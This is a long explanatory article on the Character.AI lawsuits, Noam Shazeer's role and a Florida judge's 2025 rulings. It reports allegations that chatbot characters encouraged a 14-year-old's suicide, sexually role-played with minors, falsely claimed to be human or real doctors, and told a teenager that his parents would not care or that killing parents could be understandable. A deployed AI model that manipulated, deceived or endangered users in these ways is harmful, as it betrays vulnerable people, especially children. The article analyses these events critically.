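# The Character.AI lawsuits and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer

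## Noam Shazeer and the making of Character.AI, 2017 to August 2024

Noam Shazeer is an American software engineer who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He later co-founded Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots that hold long, personal conversations in a steady persona, often as a friend or romantic partner. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired him from Google, where he was helping to lead work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. People objected because families had sued Character.AI, and Shazeer personally, over harm to children, including the death by suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in February 2024. In *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*, an article for the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré quoted Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, who had said early in 2025 that Shazeer and his co-founder,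 Daniel De Freitas, "should not have the right to keep building products for people".

That is an objection to Shazeer's product-safety record, the known history of how products performed and how the people in charge handled the risks while he had authority over them. At Character.AI, that record runs from November 2021, when he and De Freitas incorporated the company, to August 2024, when both returned to Google. OpenAI's safety reputation is a separate matter. It is what outsiders believe about how well the lab prevents harm, and those beliefs can be too generous or too harsh. A hire can quickly change that reputation even if OpenAI's safeguards stay the same.

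Much of the public evidence about Character.AI comes from lawsuits, and legal documents differ in what they establish. An allegation is one side's claim. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that chatbots had "sexually groomed" Sewell Setzer. Grooming means building a child's trust and attachment in order to abuse them, and no court has found that a chatbot did this. A ruling is a judge's decision on a specific question. Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case early, and a judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge refused, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, so the case could go forward with the cause of Setzer's death still unproved. A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually before anyone has proved anything. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI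 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported a settlement in principle, with the formal documents still to be written and signed, and found no admission of liability in the court filings.

### The chatbot Google would not release

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and moved in 2012 to Google Brain, its deep-learning research group. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer while he was there. Earlier language models mostly read a text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the last. A transformer handles the words in parallel through an operation called attention. For each word, the model scores how relevant the other words are, turns the scores into weights, and mixes in information from those words in proportion. The eight authors declared equal contributions. A footnote credits Shazeer with the scoring rule, which multiplies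 two words' lists of numbers together and divides by the square root of the lists' length. It also credits him with running several attention operations side by side and with a way of marking word positions. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with the initial idea of building on attention.

The chatbot, called Meena, began with De Freitas, who had wanted to build one since childhood and started it in the fifth of working time that Google let staff spend on their own ideas. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) presented Meena to the public in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana is De Freitas's other surname). They thanked Shazeer for help but did not list him as a member of the project, so press accounts slightly overstate his role when they say, as they tend to, that he and De Freitas built it together. De Freitas and Luong also made an early public statement of Google's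 caution, writing that they were not releasing a demonstration outside Google given the challenges of safety and bias.

Shazeer then joined the work, and the team moved the chatbot onto far larger models and renamed it LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which Shazeer co-authored, describes a version with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, about fifty times as many as Meena had. To make it safer, paid raters labelled replies from some 8,000 dialogues against a list of safety objectives, and the researchers trained the model to predict those labels. In use, LaMDA drafted several replies, discarded those with low predicted safety scores, and ranked the rest by quality.

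In the LaMDA paper, published in January 2022, eight months before Character.AI opened to the public, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that the method did not capture harms that build up slowly, such as a user's growing emotional dependency. They also noted that people may ascribe a personality to such a system, which could be used to deceive or manipulate them. Both remarks appear in a long list of limitations in a paper with dozens of authors, so it would be unfair to read them as Shazeer's forecast of what followed.

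Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, gives the fullest account of why Google held the chatbot back. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access, then tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once saying that the program fell short of company standards for the safety and fairness of AI systems. A Google spokesman said that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day. Current and former employees said executives also worried about the company's reputation and its advertising business. In Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), Shazeer said that large companies face "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun.

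These explanations are compatible, and all of them are probably partly true. Critics of the OpenAI hire emphasize the safety explanation, which is well attested because Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, gave it on the record. But the reported concerns were fairness, accuracy and offensive output, and nobody in the Journal's account describes a reviewer who worried about a teenager falling in love with the chatbot. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November.

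### How a character works

A character on Character.AI is a persona that runs on the company's language model and is usually made by a user. To make one, the user fills in a form that requires only a name and a greeting, which opens every chat. The user can also add a short description, a longer one of up to 500 characters of text, and a "definition" of up to 32,000. The definition often includes invented sample dialogue, from which the model picks up how the character talks. The user then makes the character public, unlisted or private. Digital Trends wrote that users generally can create characters, without having to be a notable figure or portray one.

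In each chat, the language model receives the persona text and the recent conversation, then predicts a plausible next reply. At first, the model could take in only a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Shazeer told Wang in September 2023 that a "lifelong friend" therefore remembered about the last half hour. The company added filters to this process. Users could rate a reply from one to four stars, and the ratings slightly influenced later replies, mainly from the same character but to some extent across the whole service.

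A chatbot's persona can be set with very little text. Thoppilan and colleagues had already made LaMDA play Mount Everest by giving it a single greeting in the mountain's voice, and raters judged 91 per cent of its replies consistent with the role. Character.AI's users created characters in much the same way. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected the greetings of 2.1 million English-language characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 33 per cent had a long description and only 4 per cent had a definition. Shazeer said in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), that the model probably already knows how a famous figure should behave.

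The division of labour between users and the company is central to the lawsuits. Users wrote the characters' names, greetings, descriptions and sample dialogue. The company trained the model, set the filters, designed the character-creation form and the rating scheme, chose what to feature on the home page, and decided who could open an account. No person wrote the replies, which the model generated anew each time.

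Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by a defective product or missing warnings. Character.AI looks like a manufacturer if a harmful reply comes from the model's design, but if the reply comes from a user's script, the company can argue that it resembles a website hosting other people's writing. The families who sued in Texas took the first view, alleging that the company keeps complete control of both the model and the characters, according to National Law Review's *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance*. That is plainly right about the model but overstated about the characters, because a creator who writes a 32,000-character backstory has some say in the result. Lee and Joseph's figures suggest that few creators wrote that much, but they count chatbot characters rather than conversations, and the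 most popular characters may well be the most carefully written.

### What Shazeer said about releasing it

The *No Priors* interview appeared on 13 April 2023 (Harrison Dupré dates it to December). When the hosts asked about people who spent many hours a day on the site, Shazeer said the aim had always been to "get something out there and let users decide what they think it's good for". Active users averaged about two hours a day, which he called a great metric because it meant people were finding some sort of value. He said many users were lonely or troubled and needed someone to talk to. Some announced that a video-game character was their new therapist, he said, and he thought the emotional uses were "terrific".

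He also said that the company told users everything characters said was fiction, and that it had filters meant to block pornography and stop characters from encouraging people to hurt themselves or others. Some users had protested the pornography filter. He did not mention any age check in his answer. Around the end of 2025, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, users entered their own date of birth and nobody verified it. Character.AI did not announce an age-verification system until October 2025, Nolan reports, so a child who entered a false date of birth in 2023 would very likely have got in. The company introduced a separate model for users under 18 in December 2024, after both founders had left.

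By September 2023 Shazeer had a fuller argument for launching quickly. He told Wang that a chatbot that acts as a doctor takes a long time to launch because its makers must be very careful about false information. One that acts as a friend can launch quickly, he said, because it is entertainment, where making things up is a feature. "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?" he asked. He wanted to push the technology ahead at once rather than "in 5 years when we solve all the problems". He also distrusted rules written for particular uses because he thought they do not generalise. He told Axios HQ that a company of about 35 people would never think of all the best uses, but millions of users might.

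Shazeer's comparison with a comic book is weak because a comic book doesn't answer a lonely reader for two hours a day. His case for moving fast treats falsehood as the danger, and if that were the danger, a fictional friend would indeed be safer than a doctor. But the risk that Thoppilan and colleagues had left unmeasured was dependency, which doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. In Shazeer's defense, nothing in the interviews suggests that he knew of a particular child in danger, and he did say that there were filters against the worst outcomes. Investors in Character.AI conducted both interviews, which may be why nobody pressed him about children. Elad Gil, a host of *No Priors*, had put in money, and Wang worked for Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor.

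### Growth, and the return to Google

Character.AI opened a test version to the public on 16 September 2022. In March 2023 investors put in $150 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) wrote that millions of users averaged two hours a day. Shazeer said on *No Priors* that the average covered only people who had sent a message that day. The mobile app, released in May 2023, was downloaded more than 1.7 million times within a week. By September users had sent more than 20 billion messages. The site had 3.5 million daily visitors in January 2024, most of them aged 16 to 30. Lee and Joseph cite press figures of over 20 million monthly users for October 2024, with more than half of the audience aged 24 or under. None of these figures shows how many users were minors.

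Character.AI was popular, but Huang, writing for the technology news site The Information, reported that larger rivals had begun to encroach and that its lead had shrunk. In August 2024 it made a licence-and-hire deal with Google, which licensed its technology and hired its leaders without buying the company. Sources disagree on the month, but Willison (2024), a programmer's running log of AI news, quotes the company's announcement under the date 2 August. The Wall Street Journal reported the price, about $2.7 billion, in September.

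That money bought Google a non-exclusive licence, so Character.AI remained free to license the same technology to others. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that 30 researchers, out of roughly 130 employees, joined Google with Shazeer and De Freitas to work on Gemini. The Journal, in a report excerpted by OODA Loop, said the licence was the official reason for the payment, but that people inside Google widely regarded Shazeer's return as the main one.

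Shazeer's payout is known only from estimates. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* repeats the Journal's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars. A more specific estimate puts his stake in the company at 30 to 40 per cent and his payout at $750 million to $1 billion. Those figures are consistent with The Batch's report that investors got $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the $1 billion valuation. That implies the company was worth about $2.5 billion, and 30 to 40 per cent of that is $750 million to $1 billion before tax.

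Character.AI continued operating without its founders. The Batch reported that it would stop developing its own models and use open ones such as Meta's Llama, while the company said in its announcement that it would use outside models alongside its own. The model that Setzer had talked to dated from before the founders left. US antitrust enforcers later examined whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a formal merger review (Fortune, 2025). Because Google had not bought the company, Character Technologies was still a separate business with its own users and legal liabilities when Garcia sued it in October 2024.

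## The death of Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit, 2024

Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, a month before his fifteenth birthday. (Futurism's article of June 2026 wrongly puts the death in April.) In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in the federal court in Orlando. Her lawyers, Bergman, Marquez-Garrett, Draper and colleagues (2024), set out her case in a 93-page *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*.

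Garcia amended the complaint in November, after the court asked for details of Google's citizenship, according to Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son's Suicide* (2024). A federal court can generally hear a dispute under state law only if the two sides come from different states. The amended complaint also accused Google, for the first time, of aiding and abetting Character.AI. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises the amended complaint, assuming that her allegations are true. The allegations were never tested at trial because the parties settled.

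### Ten months on the app

Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. At the time, the app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. By May or June, Garcia alleges, he had become withdrawn, was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was often tired in class. The school cited him six times for lateness and once disciplined him for falling asleep. When his parents took his phone away, he searched for it or for an old device that would still run the app. Late in 2023 he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version with the cash card he used for snacks.

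His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and advised less social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew he was using Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers later cited the therapist's talk of addiction as a sign that the app had caused his decline. That is weak support, because the therapist didn't know he used the app and so could not have traced his illness to it. The timing of his decline is more suggestive, though it can't rule out other causes on its own.

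Most of Sewell's conversations were with characters named after people in the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. He role-played as characters such as Aegon and Daenero. The exchanges were romantic and, with several characters, sexual, although Garcia says he had mentioned his age in his chats. He once told the Daenerys character that his world was cruel but that he would keep living and try to get back to her. The character asked him to stay faithful and to ignore other women's romantic or sexual interest. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character and that both of them became depressed when they were apart.

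The two sides dispute how much of the sexual text the model produced. Users could edit a character's replies, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledged that some messages in Sewell's account were labeled "edited". They could not recover the originals, which might have been milder or worse. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten the most graphic replies himself. If Ruoti was right, the claim that the product pushed sexual content on Sewell is weaker, but the edits do not explain the unedited replies or the conversations about suicide.

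In one of those conversations, after Sewell had talked about wanting to die, the Daenerys chatbot returned to the subject several times and asked whether he had a plan. When he voiced a doubt, the chatbot replied that it was not a reason to hold back. In another conversation, from 2023, the chatbot ignored what he had said and began sexual role play.

On 23 February 2024 Sewell talked back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day that it was painful to have Dany constantly on his mind. Garcia learned only after his death that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone. He promised Dany that he would come home to her, and the chatbot replied that he should come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he could come home right now, the chatbot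 urged him to do so. He died that evening.

The last messages don't mention death. Out of context they read like lines from a love story, and a model trained to continue stories would naturally continue that one. A filter that looked for words about suicide would probably have missed them. The earlier conversations are better evidence of a failure in the product, because Sewell wrote explicitly about suicide more than once and the role play continued.

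### What the lawyers meant by grooming

Garcia's complaint accuses the defendants of exposing children to being "groomed into sexually compromising situations" but does not define grooming. The same two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, were more specific when they sued for two Texas families that December. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) describes chatbots that won a boy's trust with declarations of love, shared a secret with him, turned him against his family and treated violent and sexual acts as normal. In a Tech Justice Law Project press release about Garcia's case, the group's director, Meetali Jain, called the platform itself "the predator".

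The Texas lawyers explained why a chatbot might act like a groomer: the model imitates manipulative conversations in its training data, and the company tuned it to keep people talking. Under this explanation, the chatbot need not want anything from the child, as a human groomer does. That is easier to believe than the stronger charge in Garcia's complaint, that the founders knew they were releasing an abusive product and aimed it at children anyway. The lawyers made many of their claims about the defendants' knowledge and motives "on information and belief", a phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

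### The design features Garcia blamed

The complaint first objects to the characters' human-like design. Characters stuttered to convey nerves and used sounds such as "uhm" and "heh". Before a reply appeared, the screen showed the three dots that messaging apps use when a person is typing. Many characters insisted that they were real people when asked. In August 2024, one of the lawyers' testers posed as a 13-year-old and asked a featured character called Mental Health Helper whether it was a real doctor. It replied that it was a real person and not a bot. A small on-screen notice reminded users that everything characters said was made up, but the lawyers argued that users could easily overlook it and that the characters contradicted it.

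They also quoted the LaMDA paper, which both founders had co-written at Google. The paper observed that people bring social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the systems are not human. This is some of the firmest evidence in the complaint about what the founders knew, though it shows knowledge of a general tendency, not of danger to a particular child. The observation also suggests that a disclaimer would not have been enough. Garcia alleged that Sewell did not understand that Daenerys was not real, but he could have become dependent on the character even if he had understood.

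The complaint also describes a test of the site's age checks. The same tester gave a date of birth exactly 13 years before the day of registration, which Bergman and colleagues say the industry recognises as a probable lie, and the site opened the account. It then recommended characters that engaged in sexual role play with the supposed child. In one conversation the tester wrote 80 words and the model 4,135. Warnings that a reply had broken the company's guidelines appeared eight times during the testing, but the role play went on. So the company had software that could recognise at least some of this material. The lawyers ran these tests themselves, for about two hours in total and months after Sewell's death, so the tests can't establish how often this happened or what the site was like in 2023.

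Garcia criticized the company's handling of suicide, saying it had neither offered her son help nor alerted his parents. She also said it had designed the product for prolonged use. The app was free, the characters were always available, and in January 2024 the company emailed Sewell about a new feature that gave the characters voices. Garcia later told senators that AI companies hooked children with chatbots that constantly validated their emotions and had a sophisticated memory. The remark about memory may fit newer chatbots better than the one her son used, which had a memory of about half an hour.

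The lawyers thought that the company wanted long conversations because it could use them to train its models. They estimated that it cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers, who would bring in only about $1.4 million a month. From this they inferred that the real value lay in users' private conversations. But start-ups often lose money for years in the hope of charging more people later, and Shazeer had said publicly that he expected consumers to pay. The company had reason to want long conversations whether it was seeking data or future subscribers.

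Garcia's lawyers listed the changes they thought reasonable: limiting the app to adults, using the subscription fee as an age barrier, adding parental controls and better ways to report harm, making warnings prominent, and removing the chatbots' human mannerisms. They asked the court for an order requiring some of these protections, for money, and for "algorithmic disgorgement", which means deleting models built with data the company had no right to use.

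### The legal claims

The original complaint made eleven claims, most of them under Florida law. Several overlap because lawyers commonly plead the same facts under different rules in case one fails.

| Claim | Defendants named in October 2024 | What Garcia had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: failure to warn | All | The product needed a warning about its dangers, and the lack of one caused the harm |
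| Strict liability: defective design | Character.AI and Google | A defect in a product caused the harm, whether or not its maker was careless |
| Negligence per se | Character.AI | The company broke a law meant to protect people like Sewell, and this caused the harm |
| Negligence: failure to warn | Character.AI | The company owed users a duty of care and failed to give the warnings a reasonable company would give, causing harm |
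| Negligence: defective design | Character.AI | The company owed that duty and designed the app less safely than a reasonable company would, causing harm |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All | Outrageous conduct, deliberate or reckless, caused her severe distress |
| Wrongful death | All | A wrongful act or neglect caused the death |
| Survivor action | All | Sewell had claims of his own, which his estate could continue |
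| Unjust enrichment | All | Sewell gave the defendants a benefit that they knowingly kept and could not fairly keep |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | All | A deceptive or unfair practice caused actual loss |
| Loss of consortium | All | The defendants' wrongs deprived her of her son's companionship |

The defective-design claim depends on whether Character.AI is a product, and the defendants called it a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so Garcia had to blame the app's design and not just the characters' replies. Missing age checks fit that argument well, but a cruel or sexual reply fits it less easily because the harm comes through the words.

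To show that the company was responsible for its characters' words anyway, her lawyers created characters and gave them rules. They told one that it would never kiss anyone, but it kissed the tester within a few exchanges. Another was supposed never to swear but supplied a list of swear words. Bergman and colleagues concluded that the company, not the user who made a character, controlled the character's behavior. The tests show that creators had limited control, but not that the company had full control, and the lawyers conceded that nobody can guarantee that a language model will follow instructions. That concession may not matter much for the design claim, because a manufacturer that can't reliably control its product still chose to sell it.

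For her warning claims, Garcia had to connect the lack of a warning to her son's death. She said that if she had known of the danger, she would have kept him off the app and sought more help. One founder's lawyers answered that she had not claimed to regularly monitor his technology, use parental controls or read software warnings. Her negligence claim required a duty of care, which Florida law imposes on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. The defendants replied that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to prevent a suicide.

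A negligence per se claim takes its standard from another law. Garcia's amended complaint relied on a Florida statute against intentionally simulating sexual activity live online when the person responsible knows, or has reason to believe, that someone under 16 is watching. Legislators presumably had a human performer in mind, and it is far from clear that the statute covers a text exchange with a chatbot. The company argued that Garcia had not described any simulated sexual activity.

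The deceptive-practices claim concerned characters that said they were human and others that posed as licensed therapists. Garcia had to show that the deception had hurt Sewell, so her allegation that he believed in Daenerys mattered to this claim. Her unjust-enrichment claim covered his subscription fees and personal data, and the company answered that he had received the premium features he paid for. The emotional-distress claim faced the steepest legal obstacle. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact, and that the conduct must target the plaintiff or take place in her presence. Garcia did not know about the conversations while they were happening.

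All the defendants also argued that a character's output is speech, that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive it, and that Garcia's claims would restrict that right. They compared the characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which American courts treat as protected expression. If this defence had succeeded in full, it would have ended the case regardless of how the app was designed.

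### Why Google and the founders were defendants

Garcia sued Google because, in her account, Character.AI began there. She alleged, on information and belief, that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". She also alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas left to get round the rules that had kept LaMDA from release. Google later supplied Character.AI with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its models, and received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). After Sewell's death, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both men.

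That last allegation matters most for product liability. The maker of a part can be liable for a finished product if the part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. Google would not have been a supplier of parts if Character.AI had only built on its published research on transformers and LaMDA, but it could have been if it had supplied its own technology. The aiding-and-abetting claim required that Google actually knew of Character.AI's wrongdoing and gave it substantial help. Garcia pointed to internal research on the risks of Google's chatbots and to the cloud services. An amended complaint in July 2025 expanded on Google's alleged help, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

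Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model or technology. In court it added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, that investing in the company and supplying it with services did not make it an accomplice, and that it had received no direct benefit from Sewell. Google's denial is compatible with much of Garcia's account, since a company can rent out chips without designing what runs on them, but it contradicts her claim that the model originated at Google. The documents that might have settled that point never came out at a trial.

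Garcia based her case against the founders on their control, alleging that they had personally coded and designed a substantial part of the model and had directed the company's conduct. The Texas complaint repeated this and called Shazeer a majority shareholder, although the press estimated that he owned 30 to 40 per cent. Neither complaint identifies a particular safety proposal that Shazeer rejected or a warning about a child that he ignored. To show his state of mind, the lawyers relied on what had happened at Google and on his interviews. In one, with Bloomberg in May 2023, he said that the company had wanted to get the product to customers as quickly as possible and let them work out what it was good for.

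Both founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. One said he had never done business in the state, according to Law360. Garcia answered that the two men had controlled the company so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one. The founders also argued that she had not described any negligent act that either of them took part in or directed. This was a real gap in her case, although plaintiffs can seldom fill such a gap before seeing a company's internal records.

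Character.AI said publicly that it was heartbroken and offered the family its condolences. On 22 October 2024 it also announced new safety measures, including changes to its models for minors and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line. The Texas lawyers later wrote that it had acted because of the bad publicity over Garcia's suit. That is doubtful, because the court stamped her complaint the same day and her lawyers announced it the day after. The company may well have known that a lawsuit was coming. Either way, the speed of the launch supports the lawyers' other point, that such measures had been feasible.

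### What Futurism found by searching

Futurism tested Character.AI's moderation over the following weeks by looking for characters on themes the company's rules forbade and talking to some of them from accounts posing as teenagers. In November it found characters whose public profiles advertised a sexual interest in children. One, called Anderley, had already held more than 1,400 conversations, and an expert on online abuse recognised a pattern of grooming in its replies to an account posing as a 15-year-old. Futurism also reported finding dozens of characters about suicide and others that encouraged eating disorders.

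The company removed the grooming characters that Futurism had pointed out. It said their creators had broken its rules, and made the fairly damaging admission that its lists of blocked terms should have stopped some of the characters or prompted a review. Because Futurism picked out the worst characters on a site with millions, its reporting doesn't show how common such characters were or how many children came across them. But their subject was plain from their profiles, so they could be found without reading private conversations. The founders had left three months earlier, so the findings bear more directly on the company's management that autumn than on Shazeer, unless the company was still using the moderation system he left behind.

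### Two families in Texas

On 9 December 2024 two Texas families sued the same defendants. The older child, J.F., was 17 and autistic, and had downloaded the app around April 2023, when he was 15. His parents had banned social media and set his phone to block any app rated above 12, but Character.AI's rating was low enough to get through and did not rise to 17 until July 2024. This is one of the strongest details in either lawsuit, because the parents had taken precautions and the app's age rating made them ineffective.

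The family alleged that within months J.F. had almost entirely stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun to have panic attacks. He attacked his mother when she took his phone. In November 2023 she found his conversations with the chatbots. One character had described harming itself and said that it felt good for a moment, and J.F. told his mother that he had learned self-harm from the app. When he considered showing his parents his injuries, one reply said that they did not sound like people who would care. Another suggested that killing parents could be an understandable response to screen time limits. Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies* says that multiple chatbots encouraged him to harm himself.

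The Texas complaint also includes some better replies. One character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested calling a hotline. The lawyers cited this inconsistency to argue that a child's safety depended on which character the child was talking to, when a safeguard should have covered every character. J.F. had struggled at school before he used the app, so the cause of his decline is open to argument, as it is in Sewell's case, though the screenshots are harder to dismiss.

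The younger child, B.R., was 11. She had found the app at nine through an older child at a youth group and had presumably given a false age to register. Her mother said the app exposed her to sexual conversations for almost two years. The families added a claim under the federal law that restricts collecting data from children under 13, and asked the court to take the app offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects.

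Google stressed that it was a separate company, and its spokesman José Castañeda called user safety "a top concern", according to Michigan Public (2024). Shazeer and De Freitas did not reply to requests for comment. In September 2025 J.F.'s mother testified anonymously at the same Senate hearing as Garcia. She said her son was living in a residential treatment centre and needed constant monitoring, and that Character.AI had forced the family's case into private arbitration by citing terms he had accepted at 15.

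### The changes of December 2024

Three days after the Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and sexual content. New filters would check both teenagers' messages and the model's replies. Minors would no longer be able to edit a character's replies, a practice Ruoti had described in Sewell's case. The company also promised a notice after an hour of continuous use, clearer reminders that characters were not people, and extra warnings on characters presented as therapists or doctors. It planned to add parental controls in early 2025.

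These measures addressed many of the complaints in the two lawsuits, but the company still did not verify ages, so a child who claimed to be an adult would get the adult version. Moderation also remained uneven. Later in December, Futurism found characters modelled on real school shooters and their victims, and the company again removed characters after the reporters pointed them out.

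## Court rulings, a ban on minors and the settlements, 2025 to January 2026

Judge Anne Conway heard argument on the defendants' motions to dismiss Garcia's case on 28 April 2025. On 20 May she signed a 49-page order that dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida filed it the next day. Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if proven, would support her claims, not whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Because Conway is a trial judge, her reading of the law doesn't bind other courts.

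### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Conway considered the First Amendment defence in two steps. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, so she first asked whether the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and held that it could. American courts have long let sellers defend their customers' rights, as when a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

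Conway then asked whether the characters' replies were speech at all. She wrote that speech has to express something, and criticized the defendants for never explaining how the characters resembled video-game figures or people on social media. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music.

Conway looked to an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media moderation. Barrett imagined a site whose owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position. The algorithm carries out the owners' expressive choice. She then imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which posts those are, and she questioned whether any human had made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second example. She was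 "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at this stage, but the company could argue it again.

Defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In June 2025 FIRE (2025) offered a brief in support of an appeal, and its page about the case calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory, given that courts have rejected similar suits against other media for decades. This criticism has considerable merit. Conway had just accepted that the rights at stake belonged to the users, but she then asked whether a human had made an expressive choice, which is a question about the speaker. If readers have a right to receive words, it is not obvious why it should matter how the words were composed. Barrett was also writing about a tool that deletes posts, which is rather different from a character that tells a story.

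According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia's lawyers had argued in March that predictive text is not speech, and that even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful. The first argument seems hard to sustain for a product that people use to write stories. The second is more promising, although American courts keep the categories of unprotected speech narrow. Garcia's best reply is probably that much of her complaint was not about what the characters said, and the product ruling depended on that distinction.

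### Is the app a product?

Strict liability in Florida applies only to products, and the legal text that Florida's courts follow gives tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway cited a Connecticut case in which a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. The court held that the harm came from the game's expressive content, which was not a product. Courts have split over whether social media sites are products.

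Conway drew on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft. Someone hit by a Lyft driver had sued, claiming that the app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about the app itself, not any idea in it. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, holding that it is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The claims she placed on the product side concerned the lack of age checks and of ways to report harm, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

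The mannerisms do not fit well on that list, because a character's stutter is made of words. There is also a more general problem with Conway's reasoning that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. The Lyft app could have distracted a driver whatever it displayed, but an app without age checks hurts nobody until a character says something harmful. The defendants could therefore fairly say that Garcia was suing over words.

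That objection is weaker against the claim about age checks. A shop that sells lawful adult magazines to a 13-year-old does something wrong, whether or not the contents are defective. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the core issue as whether the language model was a defective product. Conway's holding was narrower and easier to defend because it concerned the app.

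John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability for AI in general. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes his argument that courts can see the injuries but not the benefits spread thinly across everyone else, so they will discourage systems that do more good than harm. He is arguing about what the law should be, whereas Conway had to apply Florida law as it was. His objection also doesn't apply to Garcia's negligence claims, which required her to show that the company had been careless.

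### The remaining claims

Conway dealt with the other disputed claims more briefly.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Survived | Nobody had custody of Sewell, but releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
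| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia did not have to show a history of heeding warnings |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Survived | Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Access to the app might not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no chance to amend | There was no physical contact, the conduct was directed at Sewell, and Garcia did not witness it |

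The negligence per se claim survived largely because neither side argued it in much depth. The deception claim survived because Sewell allegedly believed the Daenerys character was real. Garcia never alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed professionals, so that part of her complaint helped her less in court than in the press.

### Google and the founders

The court allowed Garcia's claim that Google had supplied part of Character.AI to proceed because she alleged more than the use of published research. She said that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

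The accomplice claim was harder to establish, because routine business services do not count as substantial help. Conway found the case different from a 2023 Supreme Court decision in favour of Twitter, which the Islamic State had used just as anyone else could. Garcia alleged that Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers and that Google had adapted them to Character.AI's needs.

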